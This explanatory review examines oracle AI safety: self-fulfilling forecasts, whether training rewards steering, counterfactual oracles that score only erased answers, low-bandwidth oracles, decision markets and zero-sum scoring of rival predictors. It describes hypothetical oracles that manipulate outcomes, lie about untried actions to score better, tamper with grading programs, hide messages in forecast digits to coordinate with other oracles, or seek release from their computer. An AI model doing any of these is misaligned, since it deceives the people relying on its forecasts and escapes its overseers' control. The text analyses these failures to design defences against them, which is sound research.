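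## Does ordinary training produce an oracle that ignores its effects?

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind oracle, and some kinds of training reward steering. Suppose developers train an oracle on the records of thousands of banks from before the oracle existed. Its forecasts can't affect whether those banks failed. On these records, an oracle that simply reports its estimate gets the best expected score, and so does one that picks the report that will score best after taking the report's own effects into account. The two behave differently only when depositors start reading the forecasts.

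Hudson and Treutlein call this problem underspecification, meaning that several oracles fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the developers get. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does testing the oracle on records the developers held back, since those outcomes are fixed too.

### Oracles that differ only after training

Suppose a hospital asks an oracle every week how many influenza patients to expect. A myopic oracle tries only to make this week's forecast as accurate as it can. A non-myopic oracle might instead maximize its total accuracy over all the forecasts it will ever make. Extra easy questions raise that total, so it might give an alarming forecast that prompts the hospital to ask for hourly updates. Another non-myopic oracle might minimize its total error. Extra questions raise that total too, so it might give useless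 answers until the hospital stopped consulting it. If each easy forecast has a penalty of 0.01, and so an accuracy score of 0.99, 300 extra ones add 297 points to total accuracy and 3 points to total error. During training, no answer can change which questions come next, so all three oracles behave alike.

Hudson and Treutlein think myopia is probably necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce it by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely and no current method for confirming it. They are also sceptical of defining myopia by a short period, such as a day. An oracle that optimises for how its open forecasts look at the end of the day can influence how they look with another forecast that morning, while one that optimises only for forecasts that come due that day has no incentive to forecast next month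 accurately.

Oracles can also differ in whether they keep optimizing for a forecast's accuracy after making it. Suppose the oracle forecasts in October that the hospital will admit 400 patients by New Year, and in November the hospital asks it whether opening another clinic would help. If it is still optimizing for the accuracy of its October forecast, it has an incentive to give whatever advice keeps admissions near 400. It has no such incentive if it optimized only for making the best forecast it could in October. Training on historical records can't distinguish these two kinds of oracle, because it never lets the oracle influence an outcome it has already forecast.

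The last difference concerns decision theory, and it can undo the benefit of myopia. Suppose a slightly distorted forecast would push the hospital into a more predictable routine, making later weeks easier to forecast. A myopic oracle that considers only what its forecast causes won't distort it, because that would reduce this week's accuracy and help only later forecasts. An "acausal" oracle also considers what its choice reveals about other copies of itself. It may reason that if it distorts this week's forecast, the copies that answered in earlier weeks probably did the same, which would have made this week easier to forecast. It would then distort the forecast even though its objective is only this week's score. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training produces the causal kind, but a clever acausal oracle would behave the same as a causal one on historical data.

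They do offer one argument that honesty is more likely. Both the honest oracle and the score-maximiser have to estimate the probability of the event. The score-maximiser then has to work out which number to report, which on historical data under a proper scoring rule is always its original estimate. If training favours simpler programs, it should favour the one without this extra step. An honest oracle of this kind would have no preference between forecasting 80 and 30 percent for the bank, though something would still have to determine which forecast it gave.

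Some researchers think instead that greater capability makes the score-maximiser more likely. A strong predictor makes many internal choices, such as which evidence to examine and when to stop thinking, and training shapes all of them to improve accuracy. Once the predictor can affect outcomes, it would be natural for it to use that ability to improve accuracy too. Critics reply that a half-formed version of this habit would sometimes reduce accuracy during training, which would then weaken the habit. The researchers answer that a weak predictor lacks the skill to steer, while a strong one could refrain whenever steering would hurt its accuracy. But the same reasoning would allow for an AI that predicts well in training and prints only error messages afterwards. Since good training performance is compatible with either outcome, people who expect steering need a further reason to expect it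 in particular, and the argument from internal choices is suggestive at best.

### Whether a predictor recognises itself

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the problem well known among alignment researchers. In it, a forecasting machine designed to be as accurate as possible ends up interfering with the world in ways its makers never intended. For example, its prediction that stocks will rise causes them to rise.

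In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) replied that a predictor wouldn't behave this way by default. He argued that current learning algorithms are in effect dualists about themselves. If developers include facts about the machine in its training data, it looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. It may learn that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic makes accurate forecasts without connecting that machine to its own calculations. He suspected that making the connection would take special code.

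Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she drops the forecast and looks for one that would still come true if she published it. A program that only turns data into a forecast doesn't perform this extra check. It also can't use its answer as evidence, because it hasn't produced the answer yet.

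Evan Hubinger, later lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if the data contain enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, the network will hold the same information twice, once in the machinery it uses to predict and once in its description of that machinery. Training tends to favour compact solutions, so it should merge the two, and the predictor would then identify with its model of itself. Maxwell answered that a network has no special access to its own workings, just as people don't understand neurons because they have brains. Hubinger thought this missed the point, since people know little about neurons but have very good models of themselves.

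More recent experiments give Hubinger's side some support. Researchers trained language models on facts about their own behaviour, and each model then predicted its own answers to hypothetical prompts better than a different model trained on the same facts did. This suggests that models have some privileged information about themselves. However, a model that can predict its own answers doesn't necessarily choose them for their effects.

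A predictor may need only a crude model of itself to cause trouble. One commenter imagined a predictor that believes "the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips". Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. The predictor takes into account that this depends on how well he protects them, which depends on what the box tells him. It calculates that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because a worried owner would keep more records on paper and need more paperclips. Since that forecast is self-fulfilling, it is also the correct answer, and the predictor gives it. This makes the predictor's belief about the box true, even though the predictor has no goal of producing paperclips and doesn't identify itself as the box.

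Maxwell later described another route in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. In the regress that Hudson and Treutlein describe, where a predictor models a predictor that models another, each layer corrects the guess of the layer inside it. Take the candidate whose chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.4*p*. If the innermost predictor guesses 50 percent by default, the next layers predict 40, 36 and then 34 percent, approaching the self-fulfilling forecast of 33 percent. Dualism therefore protects against a predictor that deliberately selects among self-fulfilling forecasts, but it doesn't stop the predictor from arriving at one.

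### Steering as a side effect

Steve Byrnes, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, worried that steering could appear even if training never rewarded it. He considered self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by filling in hidden parts of its data, as language models do in pre-training. Suppose researchers ask such a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is …" and then train it further on articles about whatever material it names. If pyrite and hematite are both candidates, but articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system may answer hematite because the text that follows will be easier to predict.

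A commenter, interstice, objected that this would be a mistake in reasoning. Once the system has output "pyrite", it should expect a confusing article about pyrite, so the confusion is no evidence against the answer. Byrnes agreed but expected practical systems to make such mistakes. If a system rates *X* likely and *Y* unlikely, and then learns that *X* causes *Y*, it should normally raise its estimate of *Y*. If it lowers its estimate of *X* instead, it has chosen an answer partly for its consequences. People make this error too, as when they reject a well-supported claim because its implications are strange.

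In his more extreme example, a system halfway through a document that is hard to predict comes to believe that if it outputs a plea for help from inside a computer chip, somebody will feed it an endless string of zeros. The plea would be a terrible prediction of the next words, but every prediction after it would be easy. Interstice pointed out that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network after each error, makes the plea less likely because it doesn't match the words that actually came next. The easier predictions that follow don't count in the plea's favour.

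Byrnes accepted that training doesn't directly reward the plea, but thought it could still result from habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere and guessing where a passage is heading before choosing the next word. Demski wasn't convinced that this would produce strategic behaviour. He noted that a system that learns only to predict the next word from the preceding ones gains no information by looking ahead, though one that fills in blanks anywhere in a text might. Byrnes didn't know whether language models of the current type would do any of this, and asked readers to find out by experiment.

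### What three kinds of training reward

Much of the dispute came from people imagining different kinds of training, as Lukas Finnveden worked out in the comments on Maxwell's post. Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, which the predictor's answers can't affect. Finnveden was thinking of a predictor that makes forecasts and is then trained on what actually happens. He expected this second kind of training to favour predictors that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers using it could easily think they were still training on ordinary data.

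For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the difference comes down to one term. As before, *p* is the forecast, *f*(*p*) is the true probability once people have heard it, and *f*′(*p*) is the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast. If the forecast goes up slightly, the expected error changes at the rate

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + (1 − 2*p*)*f*′(*p*).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and correcting that error leads the oracle to forecast honestly. The second part comes from the forecast's effect on the event, so an oracle that follows it steers the event.

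On a fixed dataset, the second part is zero because the outcomes don't react to the predictions. Suppose candidates like the one above won 40 percent of their races before anyone published forecasts about them. An honest oracle learns to predict 40 percent, and announcing that forecast then lowers the candidate's true chance to 36 percent. This training neither rewards nor penalises steering.

Repeated retraining takes the candidate's forecast to its fixed point of 33 percent, because the training program treats each recorded result as given and so computes only the first part. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a sequel to the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, shows that full retraining and a step-by-step version of it both lead to fixed-point forecasts. (A stop-gradient is a programming device that makes training ignore the second part.) The post suggests that training on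 historical data could also produce an oracle that optimises its prediction but not the outcome. It warns that the search for a fixed point can still affect outcomes, possibly with bad consequences.

Reinforcement learning on forecasts that people have acted on is different, because it favours whatever scores well, and the scores already include the forecast's effect on the event. The training program needs no information about *f*′. At 33 percent the first part is zero but the second is about 0.13, so a lower forecast has a lower expected error. The same is true at every forecast between 33 percent and zero, so the oracle learns to announce that the candidate has no chance.

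| Training | Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, honest oracle | 40% | 36% | 0.232 |
| Repeated retraining | 33% | 33% | 0.222 |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts people acted on | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |

Whether training rewards steering depends on where the outcomes come from, so the name of the algorithm can mislead. Reinforcement learning on questions that were settled before training began gives the same signal as a fixed dataset. Even on live forecasts, reinforcement learning needs a lot of data to discover steering by trial and error. Announcing zero rather than 33 percent improves the score by only 0.022 per election on average, while a single result can change it by far more. It would take roughly 1,500 similar elections under each forecast to distinguish the improvement clearly from chance. A lender that scores millions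 of loans has that much data, but nobody has it for wars or treaties. An oracle that already understood how people react to forecasts might not need the trials.

Repeated retraining can do harm even if the model is never rewarded for steering. A shop that orders only as much bread as its model predicts can never sell more than that. If the model predicts 100 loaves and customers want 200, the shop records 100 sales, the forecast looks perfect, and retraining preserves the error. Demski describes a man who asks a predictor what he will do next and usually does it. The predictor learns his habits, he follows its predictions, and his behavior becomes increasingly regular, although this was neither his goal nor the predictor's.

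Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, showed that retraining can even favour the more reliable of two self-fulfilling forecasts. In her model, the predictor outputs one outcome each round, drawn at random according to its current probability estimates. Language models usually write text this way, since they can't list the probability of every possible speech or article. If the predictor outputs *A*, then *A* happens 99 percent of the time and *B* happens the rest of the time, but if it outputs *B*, then *B* always happens. Its estimates don't account for the influence of its forecasts. When it outputs *B* in half of the rounds, *B* happens in 50.5 percent of all rounds, so retraining raises its estimate for *B* and it outputs *B* more often. Eventually it outputs *B* every time, which makes the world as predictable as possible even though the predictor never compared the two outcomes.

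We don't know how strongly a real network would favour low-error fixed points. An argument in *Predictors as agents* is that a network predicting a world that contains its own forecasts must somehow compute a self-consistent forecast, and that training will tune this computation for low error, as it does every other part of the network. Interstice expected gradient descent to settle on the first fixed point it reached, which might not have the lowest error.

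### An early test of hidden incentives

The training signal alone doesn't determine whether an oracle ignores its effects if developers also select among the trained systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very small learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked which changes to training would reveal it.

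In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the unavoidable error from the other number in the next round. A program that ignores its effects on later rounds should keep predicting zero.

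The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so a program that always cooperates earns more in the long run. Krueger and colleagues set the program to value only the current reward, so a properly myopic program should defect.

With ordinary training, the programs passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning programs. It runs many copies at once, and after each interval it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now failed, especially in large populations with short intervals. The scoring hadn't changed, and each copy was still learning myopically. But a copy that had made its own future easier was more likely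 to be among the best when selection took place.

Some programs failed even when selection took place after every round, so selection over longer periods wasn't the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the process was also picking up a correlation. A program that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperating tends to go along with high rewards even though it doesn't cause them in that round. To check this, they used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no selection among copies. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. This is a simple case of the acausal behaviour that Hudson and Treutlein worry about, and it occurred even though Krueger and colleagues had set the algorithm to be completely myopic.

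Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy. They moved each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another program benefited from its investment. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although the smallest populations with the shortest intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The remedy didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where a program predicted which type of article each user would click and showed it at the top of the page. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the audience change faster, and after a few hundred rounds usually only one type of user was left. Among programs with more than 60 percent accuracy, those given population-based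 training changed their users more than equally accurate programs trained without it. Below 60 percent, the reverse was true, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the results show that selection can make a program use such influence, but don't measure how much influence real recommendations have. The programs were also tiny. The one that played the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, so it couldn't have understood its situation or planned anything. A large language model might be more or less likely to use its influence. But selection can produce this behavior without any understanding, and companies routinely choose among versions of a product by how well each performs in use. A company that released several versions of an oracle and kept the one with the best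 record could select for steering in the same way, even if it had trained every version on fixed historical data.

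## Does it help to train only on predictions that nobody has read?

Training an oracle only on predictions that nobody has read removes the reward for steering, but it makes training much slower and can't teach the oracle to answer some of the questions that matter most to the plan. Armstrong and O’Rourke worked out the method and called the result a counterfactual oracle, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

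Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately consider a hard case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape from its computer, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. If its operators always switched it off before reading its answer, escaping would bring it no reward. But a good answer would bring no reward either, so the oracle would have no reason to give one. They therefore reward it in a few cases where people never see the answer.

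### How erasure works

1. People ask about something they will later be able to measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. A random draw, which the oracle can't predict or influence, then decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare, perhaps one case in a hundred.
3. If the answer survives the draw, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote.
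4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*). Here *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity it predicts, *S* is the scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers are scored, so the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer.

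For a yes-or-no event, let *e* be the chance of erasure and *q* the probability of the event when nobody hears a forecast. The expected penalty for announcing *p* is

*e*[(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)].

The penalty doesn't depend on the function *f*, which gives the true probability once people have heard the forecast. If erasure is rare, the whole penalty shrinks, but it is still smallest when *p* equals *q*.

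Suppose the candidate's chance of winning is 30 percent if nobody announces a forecast, and *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.4*p* after a forecast of *p*. The counterfactual oracle announces 30 percent, and once people read this, her true chance becomes 32 percent, so the forecast is off by two points. An oracle scored on forecasts that people had read would announce zero and be off by 20 points. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when its forecast is erased before anyone reads it. In those cases, answering zero has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the honest answer of 30 percent, so training corrects it.

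Training an oracle on old records doesn't prevent its predictions from steering the world, because it can behave one way on the records and another way once people start reading its forecasts. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains how erasure differs. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether its answer is erased unread and used for training. The oracle can't tell which answers will count, so it has to treat them all alike. It also keeps learning during use, so it can adapt as the world changes.

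Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company made 70 percent of its fixed profit plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The network trained only on erased predictions, which nobody saw. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the predictions people read, because profits came out 30 percent above the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 for the company in the example would have come true, but nothing in the training leads the network towards it.

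Operators may be able to estimate this kind of error before they publish. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an oracle that has no reward and only predicts the next item in a series of observations. After an erasure, the series includes a note recording it. If the oracle assumes that the note is there, it predicts what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Without that assumption, it predicts what happens when people do. The gap between the two predictions indicates how far the forecast could influence events. For the candidate, the predictions are 30 and 33 percent. A gap of 50 points for a bank would be a good reason not to publish.

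### Why the incentive and the ability never coincide

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the design with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram includes the system's decision and its reward. They prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The system is able to influence it only if a chain of arrows also leads there from the decision.

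An ordinary oracle has both. Its answer affects the world because people read it, and the world affects the reward because the outcome determines the score. A counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two links:

| Case | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

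The oracle's reward is zero whenever people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing events in that case. If the draw erases the answer, a more predictable world would increase the oracle's reward, but the oracle has no way to make the world more predictable because nobody reads the answer.

A second paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), contains a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other, and the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads it.

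These diagrams are right only if the influences they leave out do not exist. The argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the grading program, or if it cares about its reward on later questions. It also assumes that training produces a system that pursues the reward in the diagram. Dai objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as safe, partly for this reason. One oracle might try to match its prediction to the outcome, while another tries to make the grading program report a good score. They behave identically until one finds a way to tamper with the program. Even the first might try to change the outcome if it could escape its computer. Developers would need an oracle that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, which a commenter on Dai's post called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

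### What erasure costs

If developers erase one answer in a hundred at random and train only on those, they lose 99 percent of the possible training signal. An oracle that needs 10,000 graded answers has to answer a million questions, and for forecasts a year ahead, the first grades arrive after a year. Erasing half of the answers would reduce the number of questions to 20,000, but people could then read only half of the answers. Developers would need fewer questions if they trained the oracle on historical records first, then used erased answers to teach it what it couldn't learn from the records.

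### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list of answers they believe to be safe. The shortest useful list is yes and no. For longer answers, the operators estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and allow only shorter ones. A list might name 11 companies, for example, and the oracle has to say whose shares will do best next week. It earns a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.9 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst.

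This oracle can't send people the design of a weapon, but it can still influence the outcome it is predicting. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome can make it likely. One example is whether a shaky bank will fail, since answering "yes" may start a bank run that causes the failure.

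The reward must also depend on only one answer. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles could do this together. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But even if all 32 messages are safe individually, some of the 1,024 combinations may not be, and both oracles would gain from a combination that persuaded people to release them. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before running the second oracle. This works only if people can check the first half by itself.

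### Erasing answers only in a model

Koen Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* shows people every answer. The system learns a model of the world from real observations, then builds a second model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would score best in the second model and displays that answer in the real world.

People in the real world never see a blank screen, so the system has no examples of what it is supposed to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures provide such examples. Holtman suggests using occasions when people asked about something else. For instance, if the screen showed a forecast of wheat prices during an election campaign, the election result is evidence of how elections turn out without an election forecast from the oracle.

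Training only on predictions that nobody has read helps less with questions that people ask all the time. If the oracle has published a forecast for every recent election, it can only extrapolate to an election without a published forecast, and nobody can check whether the 30 percent chance it gives a candidate in that case is right. Erasing a few forecasts before anyone reads them would provide a check, but people would have to go without those answers.

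### Asking the same question again

If the draw erases the answer to an important question, people will want to ask it again. The second answer then affects the outcome that the system uses to grade the first. If people keep asking until they get an answer they can read, every election used to grade the oracle will have a published forecast. Training then leads the oracle to the self-fulfilling forecast of 33.3 percent for the candidate instead of 30 percent. For a bank with several self-fulfilling forecasts, something again has to determine which one the oracle gives.

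Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid people from asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. This rule is hard to enforce because, as Hudson and Treutlein point out, people can rephrase a question or break it into parts. An answer about the candidate's opponent reveals much of what the erasure was meant to hide. The operators could use a single draw for a group of related questions and refuse to answer any of them until the outcome is known. But somebody would have to decide which questions are related, and people would have to accept not getting an answer even when they badly want one.

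### Oracles that read each other

Erasing one laboratory's forecasts doesn't hide another's, so self-fulfilling forecasts can return, as in Hudson and Treutlein's semiconductor example. Suppose two oracles forecast the candidate's chances, each accounting for the effect of the other's forecast but not its own, and donors react to either forecast in the same way. If the first oracle announces 30 percent, her chance becomes 32 percent, so the second announces 32. That raises her chance to 32.8 percent, which the first oracle announces next. The forecasts then rise to 33.1 percent and settle at 33.3, where each is accurate given the other.

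This does no harm in the candidate's case, and the final forecast is more accurate than the first. But only one forecast about her is self-fulfilling. If two forecasts about a bank were self-fulfilling, the oracles could settle on the one that ruins it, even though neither oracle was trying to.

If two laboratories each erase one forecast in a hundred, chosen by separate random draws, both forecasts are erased in only one case in 10,000, and the laboratories get almost no examples of a world without forecasts. They could prevent this by sharing one random draw that erases both forecasts or neither. Sharing a draw requires rivals to cooperate, and it doesn't cover a third laboratory that refuses to take part.

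Oracles might also help each other deliberately. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when the draw erases its answer, and with separate draws people will usually still read the other oracle's answer. Each oracle could therefore hide a message in the last digits of its forecast that leads people to build an AI, which then makes the other oracle's forecasts come true. Neither oracle gains from its own message, so two oracles that considered only what their answers cause would not do this. But an acausal oracle could give such an oracle a reason to take part by committing to hide a message only if the other did. A shared draw prevents this too, because nobody reads either message when the oracles are rewarded. Rounding the forecasts would leave less room for hidden messages.

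A shared draw doesn't help if an oracle predicts that a hostile AI or government will take over the grading program before the answer is graded. The oracle may then give whatever answer it predicts whoever takes over would reward. Dai lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved. Asking only about the near future would reduce the risk, since the takeover would have to happen sooner.

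### An imagined world that builds another oracle

An oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle and ask it. If the new oracle also predicted a world without itself, people in that world might build a third, and so on. Hudson and Treutlein expect the answers passed back along this chain to reach a self-fulfilling forecast, which the original oracle then gives. Holtman's design has a similar weakness if people in the model respond to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle.

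One solution is to ask the oracle for predictions about a world in which nobody can build an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein see three drawbacks. Such a world is very different from ours, so the predictions might still provide useful alignment research but not good policies for delaying dangerous AI. Developers can't train an oracle on such a world, because no random draw will produce a case from it. It is also unclear what else to exclude, since trading programs and human forecasters make self-fulfilling predictions too.

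A less drastic change is to imagine that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. People would then have no reason to build another oracle, because they couldn't read its answers either. Hudson and Treutlein instead propose using the simpler forecaster that they also use to stop the regress. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but someone other than the oracle must choose the forecaster.

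### Answers that matter only if people read them

Erasure works well for share prices and elections because the outcome arrives whether or not anyone reads the forecast. A question such as "will this medical treatment work?" is harder. If doctors try the treatment only when the oracle recommends it, an erased recommendation leads to no trial, so there is no result to grade the prediction against. Armstrong and O'Rourke answer that doctors must test the treatment after an erasure. The doctors would have to commit to some trials before knowing what the oracle predicts, including trials of treatments it would have advised against.

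Designs are harder still, since nobody can build a machine from plans that nobody has read. A computer could test software or a mathematical proof without showing it to anyone, but the answer would still affect at least that computer. The risk is small with a proof checker and much larger with an automated laboratory that makes whatever molecule the oracle describes.

When people have to read an answer to test it, they can use a low-bandwidth oracle and compare its choice with a random one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle picks the most promising research project from a list. The operators fund that project and another drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. The comparison is fair only if the recommendation itself doesn't attract better staff or more money to the chosen project.

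Some answers also take too long to grade. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that it could take a hundred years to find out whether a plan for the climate was right, and that following bad advice for that long would be very harmful. A plan to stop every other laboratory from building a dangerous AI is even harder to grade, because people can't carry it out without reading it and can't try a random plan alongside it for comparison.

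## Can an oracle advise on decisions without steering them?

People planning a pivotal act need to read what would follow from each option before they act, so an oracle whose answers are erased is no use to them. They can instead ask for conditional predictions, which forecast what would follow from a given action. Suppose doctors ask for a patient's risk of death with treatment and without it. Each figure already assumes what the doctors will do, so their reaction can't make it false. Hudson argues that a forecast affects the outcome through people's reactions to it, so one that takes the reaction as given loses this influence.

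However, the oracle can influence which action people choose, and they test only its forecast for that action. If the doctors treat the patient, nobody learns whether he would have died without treatment. The oracle can therefore give a false forecast for an action without penalty, as long as the forecast keeps people from taking that action.

### A lie that nobody can expose

Suppose a government wants to stop a dangerous AI project and has two options. Action A, a treaty, would succeed with probability 50 percent, and action B, an export ban, with probability 10 percent. The government takes whichever action the oracle says is more likely to succeed, and the developers score the oracle by the squared error of its forecast for that action.

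If the oracle is honest, the government chooses A, and the expected error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the oracle calls A hopeless and tells the truth about B, the government chooses B, and the expected error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie cuts the government's chance of success from 50% to 10% but improves the oracle's record, because its forecast for B was accurate and A is never tried, so nobody will find out that its forecast for A was false.

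Hudson gives a medical example in which intensive care would lower a patient's risk of death from 90 percent to 20 percent. If the oracle reports this honestly, the patient is treated and the oracle's expected error is 0.16. If it instead claims that his risk with treatment is above 90 percent, he goes untreated and its expected error falls to 0.09. If treatment lowered his risk to 10 percent, the oracle would gain nothing by lying, because a 10 percent risk is as predictable as a 90 percent one.

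Changing the penalty formula doesn't solve the problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a user always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single oracle a reliable incentive to reveal the best action and forecast it honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a correct forecast of failure earns as much as an equally confident, correct forecast of success. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the oracle is graded with the logarithmic score. If the oracle is honest, the user takes the better action and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the user takes the worse one and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

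An asymmetric rule can avoid this result by rewarding the oracle more when things go well. But somebody then has to specify what "well" means, and the oracle has an incentive to bring about whatever they specify. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, from October 2025, proves more broadly that when forecasts can affect outcomes, the only rules that are proper in general are constant ones, which give every forecast the same score and so don't reward accuracy.

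### Decision markets and the cost of random choices

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In a decision market, experts bet on what would result from each of several actions. The decision-maker looks at the forecasts, picks an action and cancels all bets on the others.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses a decision market to choose between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 percent for A and 80 percent for B. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, so this expert can earn money only by correcting A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's forecast below 70 percent, so that B looks worse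 than A and the manager hires A.

Their remedy is to choose at random, with every action having some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the action chosen. In the government's case, suppose it takes the action with the higher forecast 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent of the time. The oracle's error on the rarely chosen action then counts a hundredfold. The chance of choosing an action cancels against the division, so the oracle's expected penalty is simply the sum of its expected errors on both actions:

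- An honest oracle has an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.
- An oracle that calls A hopeless has an expected penalty of 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59.

Random choice without the division would not be enough. The government would so rarely catch the lie that the lying oracle's expected penalty would be about 0.09, compared with about 0.25 for the honest oracle.

Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of honesty is possible only if every action has some chance of being taken. If the decision-maker will never take an action, the oracle's beliefs about it can't affect the score. They also show that the decision-maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero, because the payments for that action grow in inverse proportion to its chance. A decision-maker with a fixed budget can give each action the smallest chance the budget allows and give the remaining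 probability to the preferred action.

They doubt that anyone would keep to such a scheme, since managers don't want to hire the slower developer because of a random draw. The problem is far worse for a pivotal act. The options may include one that would kill everybody, and no sensible group would give it even a small chance of being chosen. But if the group rules out every action that the oracle calls catastrophic, the oracle can eliminate any good plan by calling it catastrophic. Hudson points out that training is also a problem, because very small probabilities require very large amounts of data. If an action has a one in a million chance of being chosen, the developers will see its outcome about once in a million decisions.

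### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution, presented at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, is to ask two predictors for the same conditional forecasts and score each by its own result minus the other's, so the two scores always add up to zero.

The effect is easy to see with squared error, which combines the inaccuracy of a forecast with the unpredictability of the outcome. The unpredictability is the same for both predictors, so subtracting one error from the other removes it. If the chosen action succeeds with probability *q*, the first predictor's expected score is

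(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²,

where *p*₁ is its own forecast and *p*₂ is its rival's. Only the inaccuracy of the two forecasts is left. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whether the government chooses A or B, so neither gains from a more predictable action. The same cancellation answers a reader who asked whether rivals might try to make the world harder to predict. Hudson replied that this would hurt every predictor equally and so wouldn't help any of them.

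The predictors could still both lie, and the way the user handles disagreement has to prevent this. In Hudson's main version, the user believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Here are the expected scores in the government's case, with a true success rate of 50 percent for A and 10 percent for B:

| Forecasts | Action chosen | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
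|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| First calls A hopeless, second honest | A | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both call A hopeless | B | 0 | 0 |
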